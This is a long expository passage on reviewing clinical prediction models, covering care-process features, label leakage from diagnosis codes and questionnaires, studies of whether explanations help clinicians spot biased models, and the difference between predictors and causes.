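Several of the nine sources contributed to this problem. The filled-in average let a rule separate tested from untested patients, the decision to test reflected how staff cared for the patient, and intubation was a treatment that marked severe illness. A model could also use the other features to predict with 97% accuracy whether a patient was intubated, whereas always guessing "not intubated" would be right roughly 70% of the time. Removing the oxygen ratio alone would therefore have left much of the problem.

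The oxygen ratio was also the most important feature in both a separate mortality model and the clinicians' answers. A reviewer who compared only the top of the two lists would have counted this as strong agreement, even though the ratio ranked first for different reasons in each.

The clinicians' answers were not the only clue. Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan had already warned the researchers about filling in this ratio.

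**Old age.** Two rules described patients aged about 74 and over, with a typical age of 81, who were mostly alert. The clinicians ranked the two groups' risk 48 and 44 places too high. Gennatas and colleagues conclude that clinicians overestimate the danger of old age in patients otherwise in reasonable condition, and suggest investigating whether this affects treatment decisions.

That may be right, but the paper doesn't rule out a fault in the data. The median oxygen ratio in both groups was 332.6, exactly the average used to fill in missing values, so many of these older patients had probably not had the test. Staff rarely intubated untested patients, which could explain part of the low death rate. The clinicians saw 332.6 and had no way to know that it often meant "not tested". Comparing only older patients who had a real measurement would show whether the clinicians were still wrong.

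**Urea and bilirubin.** In four rules, the clinicians underestimated the risk from high urea or bilirubin, which suggest kidney and liver trouble respectively. Earlier research had linked both to death in seriously ill patients. The best explanation is that the clinicians were mistaken, so the model should keep the effect.

### Dropping the disputed rules

Gennatas and colleagues also tested whether the clinicians' answers could improve the model without anyone tracing each fault. They sorted the rules by the absolute difference in ranking and removed them in stages, starting with the most disputed, retraining the model after each stage. They trained all of the models on the original data.

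| Patients used for testing | Effect of dropping the most disputed rules |
| --- | --- |
| Held-out patients from the original data | AUC fell |
| The same hospital stays after the database was rebuilt with some features recoded | AUC rose |
| New patients from 2008 to 2012 | AUC rose |

Using the clinicians' answers to drop disputed rules also reduced the amount of training data needed. With only the less disputed rules, the model reached its best accuracy on the later release after training on about 400 patients, compared with about 800 for the full set. This advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested the model on the later release. Keeping only the 53 least disputed rules removed too many, and accuracy fell on the recoded and later data too.

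This is probably because some of the disputed rules reflected real patterns in the original dataset, such as the one created by the filled-in oxygen ratio. Removing the rules lowered accuracy while those patterns held. When the coding or the patients changed, some of the patterns disappeared, and the model was more accurate without the rules.

This makes it hard to decide how far to trust the clinicians. The researchers also describe a gentler method that shrinks a rule's weight without dropping it. In its simplest form, the penalty on a rule is proportional to

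size of the ranking difference / spread of the clinicians' answers

A rule with a difference of 40 and a spread of 0.5 gets a score of 80. If the clinicians had disagreed more and the spread were 1, the score would be 40. Another setting controls how much weight these scores get overall. Developers normally choose such a setting by testing on held-out patients from the same dataset, but with enough data, the setting that performs best on that test would give the scores no weight. Developers therefore need validation patients from another period or, preferably, another hospital.

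The evidence for the method is encouraging but limited. All the patients came from one hospital, and the dataset shift came from a database rebuild, which is an unusual cause. The study had no separate validation set for choosing how many rules to drop, so the best result probably looks a little better than it would on other data. The study also doesn't report results for dropping the same number of rules at random, which would show how much of the gain came from making the model smaller.

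Automatic filtering also treats every dispute alike, so it penalises the urea and bilirubin rules, where the clinicians were wrong, along with the rules that depended on intubation. Feng and colleagues' language-model filter has the same weakness. A team with a dozen strongly disputed rules has time to trace each one.

### When the order predicts more than the result

Whether a patient had the oxygen test is a care-process feature. Agniel and colleagues measured how well such features predict survival. They studied 669,452 patients from two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006 and checked whether the records showed them as alive three years later.

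For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, simply having an order for the test was associated with survival, after adjusting for age, sex and race. Patients with an order were usually more likely to die, but they were less likely to die for 22 tests, including cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors order at routine check-ups. A model could therefore treat a cholesterol test as protective even if the data contained no errors.

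The time of a test also predicted survival. Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. survived less often (85.4%) than patients tested at 4 p.m. whose count was abnormally high (91.4%) or abnormally low (93.0%). Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless a patient looks ill. Patients tested at night were also more likely to be staying in hospital, but this explained only part of the difference.

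Among patients who had had the same test at least twice, either timing or the result improved predictions for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of these (68%). This doesn't mean that 68% of a typical model's accuracy comes from care processes. The researchers deliberately used simple models with one kind of test at a time, and a model that also included the patients' diagnoses would probably have gained less from the timing. Some test results also vary naturally over the day, so the hour of a test doesn't reflect only staff behaviour.

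Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, asked how well a whole model could predict using data on what staff did. They distinguished clinician-initiated data, such as a decision to order a non-routine test, from routine orders and from direct measurements of the patient. A test result counts as a measurement even if a clinician chose to order the test. They trained models on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals, using patient demographics, admission information and the hospital's charges for the first calendar day. The charges showed which tests and drugs patients received, but not test results, vital signs or notes.

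| Outcome | AUC from charges | AUC from full records | Share of the improvement over guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 | 87% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 | 78% |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 89% |

The last column compares how far each model got above 0.5, so for death in hospital it is 0.39 / 0.45.

The full-record figures come from an earlier study of different hospitals, so this isn't a direct comparison. The charges also contain some physiological information indirectly. If a doctor starts a drug because of a blood result, the charge for the drug reflects that result. Age and type of admission also accounted for much of the model's performance. Still, a model can evidently reach a respectable AUC without any measurements of the patient's body.

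Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood test for heart damage. A model may learn that patients with a troponin order are more likely to be having a heart attack, but the doctor who ordered the test already suspected one. If the result is normal, the doctor may rule out a heart attack while the model still rates the patient as high risk because of the order. The doctor may then order more tests to find the reason for the high rating.

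They recommend using a model of clinicians' actions as a baseline. A tool meant to guide individual decisions should outperform this baseline, and its developers should be able to show that the improvement comes from information about the patient. Some recent work measures this. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) warns that doctors often order tests because they suspect a problem, and includes control analyses of how much the pattern of measurements contributes to the model's predictions.

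### A warning system built on nurses' records

CONCERN, the deterioration tool that nurses and prescribers discussed in interviews, deliberately uses care-process features. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) list the features of an earlier version in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. For heart rate, temperature and other vital signs, that version counts how often nurses recorded a reading or added a comment in the past 12 hours and checks whether they did so at an unusual time, but it doesn't use the readings themselves. Other features record whether nurses withheld a scheduled drug and which topics their notes mention.

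Nurses explained why some of these features predict deterioration. When a patient's oxygen level is falling, a nurse may keep turning up the oxygen supply so that the reading stays normal, and add a comment to alert the doctor. A model that used only the reading would miss the decline. The trial supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives the example of a nurse who checks vital signs every two hours when ward policy requires a check every six.

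A high CONCERN score 48 hours before a patient deteriorated was about as informative as a high score from two standard vital-sign tools 6 hours before. The claim that CONCERN gives 42 hours' more warning comes from this comparison. The 42-hour figure is an average over many patients, so an individual patient's alert won't necessarily come 42 hours earlier.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues then tested whether showing the score helped patients (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024). They randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems to display it or continue with usual care. The trial ran for a year in each system between October 2020 and October 2022 and covered 60,893 hospital stays. It excluded patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders. *Nature Medicine* published the final paper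 in 2025.

| First event during the stay | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

A hazard ratio of 0.64 means the risk of death at any moment was 36% lower. In absolute terms, mortality was 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, which NEJM Journal Watch translates into one death prevented for every 250 patients. Hospital stays were about 9% shorter, based on the rate ratio of 0.914, which doesn't match the 11.2% reported in the preprint. The increase in transfers to intensive care may partly explain the benefit, if staff moved deteriorating patients earlier.

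The table includes only deaths that were the patient's first recorded event. If a patient went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there, the analysis counted the transfer but not the death. Since CONCERN increased transfers, this could make it look better than it was. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers, so it had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers than expected. Even if all 58 extra patients had died, that would explain less than half the difference in deaths. The benefit is probably real, but a count of all deaths would give a better idea of its size.

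The trial compared seeing the score with not seeing it, so it doesn't show that nurses' recording patterns work better than vital signs would in the same display. It is still much stronger evidence for care-process features than a high AUC would be.

### When to keep a care-process feature

Whether a care-process feature is useful depends largely on who receives the prediction. A doctor may learn from CONCERN that a nurse is worried, but a doctor who ordered a troponin test learns nothing new from that order. The same order could still help a manager estimate how many beds the hospital will need tomorrow, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using models of clinicians' actions for this kind of planning.

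The feature also has to keep its meaning once people start using the tool. Suppose a model gives patients a lower risk score if nobody has ordered a lactate test, which can show that the body isn't getting enough oxygen. If doctors then order fewer of these tests for patients with low scores, a patient who gets worse may still have no test and so keep a low score. This error would be hard to see in the data used to build the model, because doctors weren't yet using its scores when the data were collected.

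The CONCERN team expected nurses' records to change in response to the tool and originally planned to update the model every three months. After an interim check at the first health system, they found no need for updates and used the same version throughout. The software also checks whether the amount of data for each feature matches past levels, which would catch a sudden change in recording but perhaps not a slow one. Short staffing is another risk, because a nurse with too many patients has less time for the extra checks that the model counts. However, the tool still appeared to help in the trial, which took place during the pandemic, when many hospitals were short of staff.

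Moving the model to another hospital is riskier. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model using care processes might be useful only in the hospitals that supplied the data, and that it would need updating as practice changes. If a new hospital's monitors send readings to the record automatically every few minutes, the number of readings won't show which patients the nurses were worried about.

Developers can't always keep the effects of care processes out of a model. If they give missing values their own category, for example, the decision to test becomes a feature, but reviewers can at least see that category and ask the nurses why nobody tested these patients.

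## Plausible features that mislead

Reviewers can recognise every feature in a model, agree with the direction of every effect and still approve a model that would fail in use. This happens most easily with label leakage, because a feature that reveals the outcome usually makes medical sense.

### Diagnosis codes completed after discharge

American hospitals record each patient's diagnoses as standard codes, mainly for billing. Staff can revise the codes during a stay and finalise them only after the patient has left. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025), Ramadan, Liu and colleagues tested how well these codes alone predict death in hospital, leaving out vital signs, laboratory results and drugs. Their data covered 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients at one Boston hospital, and about 2% of the admissions ended in death.

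On held-out admissions, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.976, and two methods that combine many decision trees had AUCs of 0.971 and 0.973. They outperformed published models that used the same database and many more kinds of features.

They did so well because the codes describe the whole stay. Ramadan and colleagues imagine a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest several days later. Early in the stay, a model could use only the pain, but a model trained on the final codes also gets the shock and the cardiac arrest. Held-out testing can't reveal the problem, because staff finalised the test patients' codes after discharge too.

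In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220, a code for brain death by 113, and a code for palliative care by 98. If a patient's other codes implied a 2% risk of death, adding the palliative-care code would raise it to 67%. Physicians would call all three codes relevant to death, correctly predict that each raises the risk, and easily explain why. But brain death is hardly a predictor, since it is itself the outcome.

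Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 well-cited prediction studies that used two versions of this database. Ninety-two of them predicted something that happened during the same admission, and 37 of those (40.2%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as features, although the database's documentation warns against it. The share could differ in studies of other hospitals' data. The review also doesn't show how much each study's accuracy depended on the codes. Some codes, such as those for diabetes, often carry over from earlier visits, so doctors would already have known about the condition.

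Developers can't always fix this by looking at dates. Some databases flag the conditions a patient already had on admission, but coders add that flag after assigning the codes. Ordinary measurements can mislead too. Suppose a nurse takes a blood pressure at 7:40 but enters it at 9:15 with the original time. The reading would appear to have been available to a model running at 8 a.m., but it wasn't. Ramadan and colleagues therefore recommend using the time at which the record system stored each value. They also want papers to state where each type of variable comes from and when it becomes available.

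### Predicting hypertension from blood-pressure drugs

A feature can be recorded before the prediction is made and still leak the outcome. In 2018, Ye and colleagues published a model that used health records from across an American state to predict who would develop hypertension within a year. Its AUC was 0.870 on data from the following year. The article discussed features such as demographics, chronic diseases and mental illness, and put the full feature ranking in an appendix.

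Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, noted from the appendix to the model's paper that five of the six most important features were lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan, all common drugs for high blood pressure. The model may therefore have been finding people who already had hypertension but had no diagnosis in their records, and a doctor could identify these patients from their prescriptions without a model.

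The criticism is convincing, but it doesn't show how much the leak affected the model's performance. Doctors prescribe some of these drugs for other conditions, such as heart failure, so a prescription doesn't prove that a patient has hypertension. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues didn't retrain the model, but asked its developers to report the AUC without the leak. They did use different data to show how large such an effect can be when predicting whether patients with COVID-19 would need intensive care. Mechanical ventilation usually starts after a patient enters intensive care, so it should not be a feature. Removing it lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.64. Among the patients the model flagged, the share who went to intensive care fell from about half to about one in six.

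### Predicting a questionnaire's result from its answers

Leakage can also come from how researchers define the outcome. *Label leakage unmasked* (Ben Ammar and Karamti, 2026) audits two public datasets that researchers have used to build autism screening models, often reporting accuracy above 95%. Each dataset contains the answers to a ten-item questionnaire, the total score, a few facts about the person, and a label for autistic traits. The label comes from the score, not from a doctor's diagnosis.

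The rule was exact for the 1,054 toddlers. All 728 who scored above 3 had a positive label, and the other 326 had a negative one. In the second dataset, of 6,075 older children, adolescents and adults, nobody who scored below 6 had a positive label, but 1,076 people who scored 6 or more had a negative one, so Ben Ammar and Karamti call this rule approximate. It may well be exact with a higher cut-off, since models that could use the score made essentially no errors.

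They then merged the datasets and trained models on three sets of features.

| Features | Best AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Score, answers and personal facts | 1.000 |
| Answers and personal facts | 0.946 |
| Personal facts only (age, sex, jaundice, family history of autism) | 0.766 |

Deleting the score did not remove the leak, because a model can largely reconstruct the score from the answers. The two higher figures show only that a computer can reproduce a scoring rule, so they give a clinician no information about who has autism.

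A review of feature names would have made these models look better than they are. The questions come from an established screening instrument, so specialists would consider all of them relevant. To notice the problem, they would need to be told how the researchers produced the outcome label. The feature sheet should therefore define the outcome label as carefully as the features and list every column used to produce it.

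### Asking when a value becomes known

*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes temporal leaks, where a model uses future data to predict earlier events, from outcome leaks, where the features contain information about the outcome. Asking whether a value is in the record at 8 a.m. catches temporal leaks but would have missed the blood-pressure drugs and the questionnaire answers. The review form therefore needs two more questions.

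| Leaking feature | In the record when the model runs? | Question that exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code for brain death | No | When does the system store this value? |
| Blood-pressure drug | Yes | Would a doctor who knew this value still need the prediction? |
| Questionnaire answer | Yes | Did anyone use this value to decide who has the outcome? |

Clinicians are best placed to answer the question about the drug. Data staff should answer the other two, which depend on how the hospital or the researchers built the dataset. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues write that no statistical method can identify leakage. That is true in the sense that the brain-death code and an excellent early predictor could produce the same AUC. Statistics can still help people decide where to look, however. For example, an AUC of 0.97 from billing codes alone is a reason to suspect leakage.

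### The right feature for the wrong reason

A feature can pass all three of these questions and still predict for a reason that reviewers wouldn't accept. When Ben Ammar and Karamti used only personal facts, the most important features were age group and age. Shuffling the age groups among people lowered the AUC by 0.194, compared with only 0.012 for family history of autism. Age is reasonable to consider in autism screening, so a reviewer who saw the list would probably approve it.

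But age also indicated which questionnaire a person had answered. About 69% of the toddlers had a positive label, compared with 30% of the older group. A model given only the dataset each person came from would have an AUC of about 0.61 on the merged data. When Ben Ammar and Karamti trained models on each dataset separately, the AUC fell from 0.766 to 0.615 for toddlers and 0.733 for the older group. Part of age's importance therefore came from merging the two datasets.

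A list of feature names doesn't show what each feature stands for in the model. "Age" would also head the list if the model had found a real change in risk over a lifetime. "Oxygen ratio" headed a list while standing partly for a breathing tube. A risk function gives reviewers more information. In the merged data, predicted risk peaked in early childhood and again in middle adulthood, which might have prompted someone to ask where the adults came from.

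Some wrong reasons for a prediction don't produce an oddly shaped curve. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, gives the example of a dataset from hospitals where doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on it could learn to predict a lower risk for women. Reviewers know that heart disease differs between the sexes, so they might accept both sex as a feature and the direction of its effect. The error is in the outcome column, which records some women with heart failure as healthy. Data from held-out patients at the same hospitals would contain the same error.

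### Explaining a feature after seeing it

Reviewers also make these faults harder to find by coming up with plausible explanations for them. For example, Ramadan and colleagues found that a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important diagnosis code in one of their tree-based models. They suggest that staff may record such a minor problem when a patient is fairly stable, so the code would signal a low risk of death.

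However, their importance score doesn't show whether the code raises or lowers the predicted risk. An intensive-care doctor could explain an increase just as well, because heavily sedated patients may not close their eyes fully and can injure their corneas. Since there is a medically sound explanation for either direction, neither explanation is evidence about the model until someone checks the direction and the patients' notes.

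Several habits of mind contribute to this. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to feel, after learning a result, that it was predictable all along. Locking reviewers' expectations before they see a curve guards against it. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A reviewer who has heard that the model is accurate may count the familiar features and skim the strange ones. Reviewers may also defer to the model, assuming that a program trained on thousands of patients has found something they missed.

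Locking does less about deference, because the reviewer can still decide afterwards that the model must be right.

Bergomi and colleagues found 86% agreement among their clinicians, which gives some idea of how strong deference can be. Of the 100 predictions the clinicians judged, 50 were wrong, so they must have accepted at least 36 wrong ones. They knew that some predictions were wrong, but they saw the correct ones first, which may have built their confidence in the model. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic. Some of those decisions were probably debatable, so accepting a "wrong" prediction was not always a mistake.

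### Explanations with the features shuffled

One way to measure this tendency is to give clinicians false explanations and see whether they notice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. Eight clinicians, four of them junior, first chose doses for 40 cases without help, then with the model's recommendation, and then with an explanation as well. The researchers compared the clinicians' doses with those of an expert panel.

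| Help given | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The explanations raised confidence clearly, but their effect on accuracy, beyond that of the recommended dose, was too small to be statistically significant.

For ten cases, He and colleagues then replaced the explanations with false ones without telling the clinicians. They shuffled the features and their contributions, and had experts check that no item happened to describe a rare but believable situation. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the junior doctors.

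Some of the clinicians probably believed the false explanations, but the researchers measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence. A doctor who recognised a false explanation and became less confident, as a good reviewer should, would also lower that score. The experiment used features from a real clinical model, but it measured doses and confidence and didn't ask clinicians whether the explanations were plausible. It therefore can't show how often clinicians approve a false feature, which a plausibility review with decoys measures directly.

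The same study shows how developers can raise plausibility without improving the model. Experts disliked some of the original explanations, so He and colleagues added medical rules to the method that calculates them. One rule, for example, made the method less likely to attribute an increase in the recommended dose to a fall in blood sugar. The share of the experts' most influential features that appeared in the explanation's top ten then rose from 58.6% to 80.6%, and the share of items with both a relevant feature and the right direction rose from 63.3% to 79.8%.

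These rules changed the explanations but not the model that chose the doses. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had dropped from 6 units to 3, and their blood sugar after lunch had risen. According to the original explanation, this combination lowered the next recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. According to the new one, it raised the dose. The rule may have corrected an estimation error, but if the model really did lower the dose, the rule hid a dangerous fault from the people most able to recognise it. Experts can't tell which happened by reviewing the new explanation, so developers who constrain explanations like this need to repeat their fidelity checks afterwards.

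### A trial with deliberately biased models

The best-known trial of whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model appeared in *JAMA* in 2023. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant reviewed online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

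The Hospitalist reports that participants saw two patients without AI, one with advice from an imaginary colleague, and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the model was reasonably accurate, and for the other three it was biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that researchers deliberately biased to give a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction. For this model, they highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, in areas well away from the lungs.

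Without AI, the participants' judgements were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps reduced the harm by about 2 points, which could easily be chance (95% interval, 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). They might have prevented more than half of the harm, so the trial doesn't show that heatmaps are useless. But clinicians still did considerably worse with a biased model and a heatmap than with no AI. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faults to be obvious and expected participants to notice them.

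More recent studies have also found little benefit from adding explanations to predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review from May 2026, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without the AI, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% with both its prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not significant. The study didn't include a deliberately biased model, which was the most important part of the 2023 trial. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

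Research is also moving from heatmaps to explanations in words. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) points out that earlier work on doctors who use language models mostly checked whether the models' diagnoses were correct and neglected how the explanations affected the doctors. Doctors could find a fluent paragraph about why an 82-year-old probably has pneumonia harder to doubt than a heatmap with a coloured patch over the spine.

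### Judging a patient and judging a model

None of these studies tested a plausibility review. Clinicians in the 2023 trial diagnosed one patient at a time, using one heatmap for each. If the patient was 82 and the model predicted pneumonia, the prediction could have been correct even though the reason was bad. Three such patients gave the clinicians little chance to notice a pattern, and their task was to find the cause of the respiratory failure, not to look for flaws in the model.

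A reviewer looking at the whole model has an easier task. Suppose predicted risk rises gently to 25% at age 79 and then jumps to 90% at 80 (invented numbers). The reviewer can see that this is wrong without diagnosing a patient, because no disease process starts at exactly 80. The reviewer also has time and has been asked to look for faults. This fits a limitation noted by the trial's researchers, that other clinicians might have understood the explanations better than those who treat patients.

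The trial still suggests that doctors using a model will probably miss a fault that gets through the review. Developers sometimes accept a doubtful feature because they expect the doctor to see the explanation and be able to overrule the model. The trial's participants had that opportunity, with a fault meant to be obvious, and mostly didn't benefit from it.

### The case against explanations

In an influential 2021 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current methods for explaining medical AI are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and that thorough testing, including at other hospitals, is a more direct way to make models safe. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues warned the same year that explaining a black-box model after the fact leaves people with "ersatz understanding",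 a false impression that they know how it works.

Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, raise further objections, including low fidelity and the risk that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause. An easily understood model can also make errors harder to spot, possibly because users have too much information to process. A company could publish an explanation that is accurate but omits embarrassing details. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) still lists unstable explanations and limited fidelity among the main failures in its field.

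Relying on testing alone also has problems. Amann and colleagues discuss a Danish system that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. On past calls, it recognised more cases than dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers with the system recognised no more cases than those without it, because they rarely acted on its alerts. The system didn't explain its alerts, which may have made them harder to trust, but it also raised many false alarms, so it is unclear whether explanations would have helped.

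The more important reply for a plausibility review is that people have found serious faults by inspecting whole models. Inspection revealed the asthma rule, the coma scores of patients with breathing tubes and the list of blood-pressure drugs, all of which ordinary held-out testing had missed. *Clinical deployment environments* (2022) accepts that explanations can't reliably show whether a particular recommendation is correct, but argues that they help developers find faults and auditors check systems. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) suggests comparing the main features behind a model's correct predictions with those behind its errors.

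The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The 2021 essay was mainly about decisions for individual patients, while the successes come from reviewing whole models, usually before they are used on patients. Both sides could accept a review that searches for faults, but not one that treats a sensible-looking explanation as proof of safety.

The successes also don't show how reliable inspection is, because we don't hear about the faults that people missed. A list of features can contain evidence of a fault without anyone recognising it. The hypertension ranking was public for more than two years before the criticism appeared, and 37 well-cited studies used diagnosis codes despite a warning against them in the database's own guidance.

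A team can roughly estimate how often its reviewers miss leaked features by adding some to the review form, such as a discharge code or a drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis. The team would need to add quite a few for the result to be reassuring. If the reviewers catch all five planted leaks, they could still be missing up to about 45% of such leaks, since a panel with that miss rate would catch all five about one time in twenty.

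## What plausibility says about causes

Clinicians who call a feature plausible often mean that it causes the outcome, or that changing it would help the patient. A prediction model can't establish either, even if none of its features leak the outcome. *Prediction or causality?*, a 2021 review of 180 observational studies from leading medical journals, found confusion between prediction and causation in 46 of them (26%). In prediction studies, the most common mistake was interpreting predictors as causes.

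### Predictor, risk factor and cause

A *predictor* is any variable that helps estimate the outcome. For example, the hour of a blood test helps predict survival, but moving a 4 a.m. test to the afternoon would not improve a patient's chance of surviving.

A *risk factor* is a variable that research has linked to the outcome, whether or not it is a cause. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo, 2026) gives the example of low education as a risk factor for poorly controlled blood sugar. The link could depend on money, understanding of health information or regular access to care, but a reader may conclude that education programmes would improve patients' blood sugar.

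A *cause* is something that, if changed, would change how often the outcome occurs. This is close to the working definition of the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, whose main example was smoking. Hill (1965) reports in *The Environment and Disease* that lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smoking doctors each year, and 2.27 per 1,000 of those who smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day. People who stop smoking lower their risk.

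### Why a prediction model can do without causes

If future patients resemble past ones and receive similar care, the patterns a model has learned will predict accurately, whatever produced them. The psychiatrists Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) make this point in their commentary *Precision psychiatry* to defend ordinary prediction models, which estimate a person's risk from variables that may or may not be causes.

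For the same reason, a feature's importance doesn't estimate what would happen if someone changed the feature. These are two different quantities:

- the risk of death among patients whose creatinine is 1;
- the risk of death if doctors brought these patients' creatinine to 1.

A prediction model estimates how risk differs between patients with high and low creatinine. If doctors lowered a patient's creatinine, the effect on that patient's risk would depend on how they lowered it. For example, muscle produces creatinine, so losing muscle can lower it, but this doesn't improve kidney function.

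*When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts* (Janse, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2025) discusses a doctor who uses an established equation for the risk of kidney failure. One input is the albumin-creatinine ratio, a measure of protein in the urine. The doctor might enter a lower ratio to see how much the patient would gain from treatment. The new risk estimate is probably wrong, for three reasons. It is based on people who already had a low ratio and may differ from this patient in other ways. Lowering the ratio takes time, and the patient remains at risk in the meantime. The ratio also may not cause kidney failure.

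SHAP values have the same limitation. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that a feature with a high SHAP value may be a proxy for something nobody measured.

### A cause that adds nothing to the model

A sound model can also omit a real cause. In this invented example, diabetes raises the risk of death only by damaging the kidneys.

| Patients | Share with kidney failure | Deaths if they have it | Deaths if they don't | All deaths |
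| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With diabetes | 40% | 20% | 5% | 11% |
| Without diabetes | 10% | 20% | 5% | 6.5% |

The last column averages over patients with and without kidney failure:

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%

Kidney failure is a *mediator* here, a step on the path from diabetes to death. Diabetes adds no information to a model that already includes kidney failure, because the risk of death is 20% with kidney failure and 5% without it, whether or not the patient has diabetes. If 2,000 of 10,000 patients have diabetes, a model would have an AUC of 0.55 using diabetes alone, and 0.65 using either kidney failure alone or both. Feature selection would therefore drop diabetes.

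A reviewer who knows that diabetes kills people might reasonably, but in this case wrongly, suspect a problem with the data when diabetes is missing from the list. The developers can check by removing every measure of kidney function and retraining the model. Diabetes should then appear, with a difference of 4.5 percentage points between patients who have it and those who don't. If it doesn't appear, the reviewer may have been right, perhaps because the hospital recorded diabetes badly.

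It would be just as wrong to conclude from the model that preventing diabetes is pointless. If the other causes of death stayed the same, preventing it would lower these patients' risk from 11% to 6.5%. But changing "diabetes" from yes to no in a patient's record would not change the model's prediction, because the entry for kidney failure would stay the same.

Real diabetes also damages the heart and blood vessels, so a model would probably still give it some weight unless other features captured that damage.

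### When the direction looks wrong

A model can give a feature the opposite effect from the one doctors expect and still predict correctly. One reason is *confounding*, where something else influences both the feature and the outcome. Suppose smoking raises the risk of death after an emergency operation from 4% to 5% in patients under 65, and from 15% to 18% in older patients. If 80% of the smokers but only 30% of the non-smokers are under 65, then 7.6% of smokers die, compared with 11.7% of non-smokers. A model that has smoking as a feature but not age will correctly predict a lower risk for the smokers in this group, but adding age would reverse the effect of smoking in the model.

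Selection into hospital can do the same, because hospital data leave out patients whom doctors sent home. Suppose 20% of pneumonia cases are severe, and doctors admit every transplant patient with pneumonia but other patients only if their case is severe. These death rates are invented too.

| Patients | Severe cases | Mild cases | Everyone with pneumonia | Admitted patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
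| Transplant | 25% | 2% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Other | 20% | 1% | 4.8% | 20% |

A transplant raises the risk of death in mild cases, in severe cases and overall. In the hospital's data it looks strongly protective, because the transplant patients there include all the mild cases.

Hill describes a similar mistake that could arise when researchers compare patients having surgery for a stomach ulcer with patients having surgery for a hernia, and ask both groups about recent crises at home. Someone with a perforated ulcer has to go to hospital at once, but someone with a hernia can wait until the crisis is over. Crises would therefore seem to cause ulcers even if they didn't. Hill notes that repeating the study in the same way might not reveal the mistake. Testing a model on held-out patients from the same hospital might not reveal this kind of mistake either.

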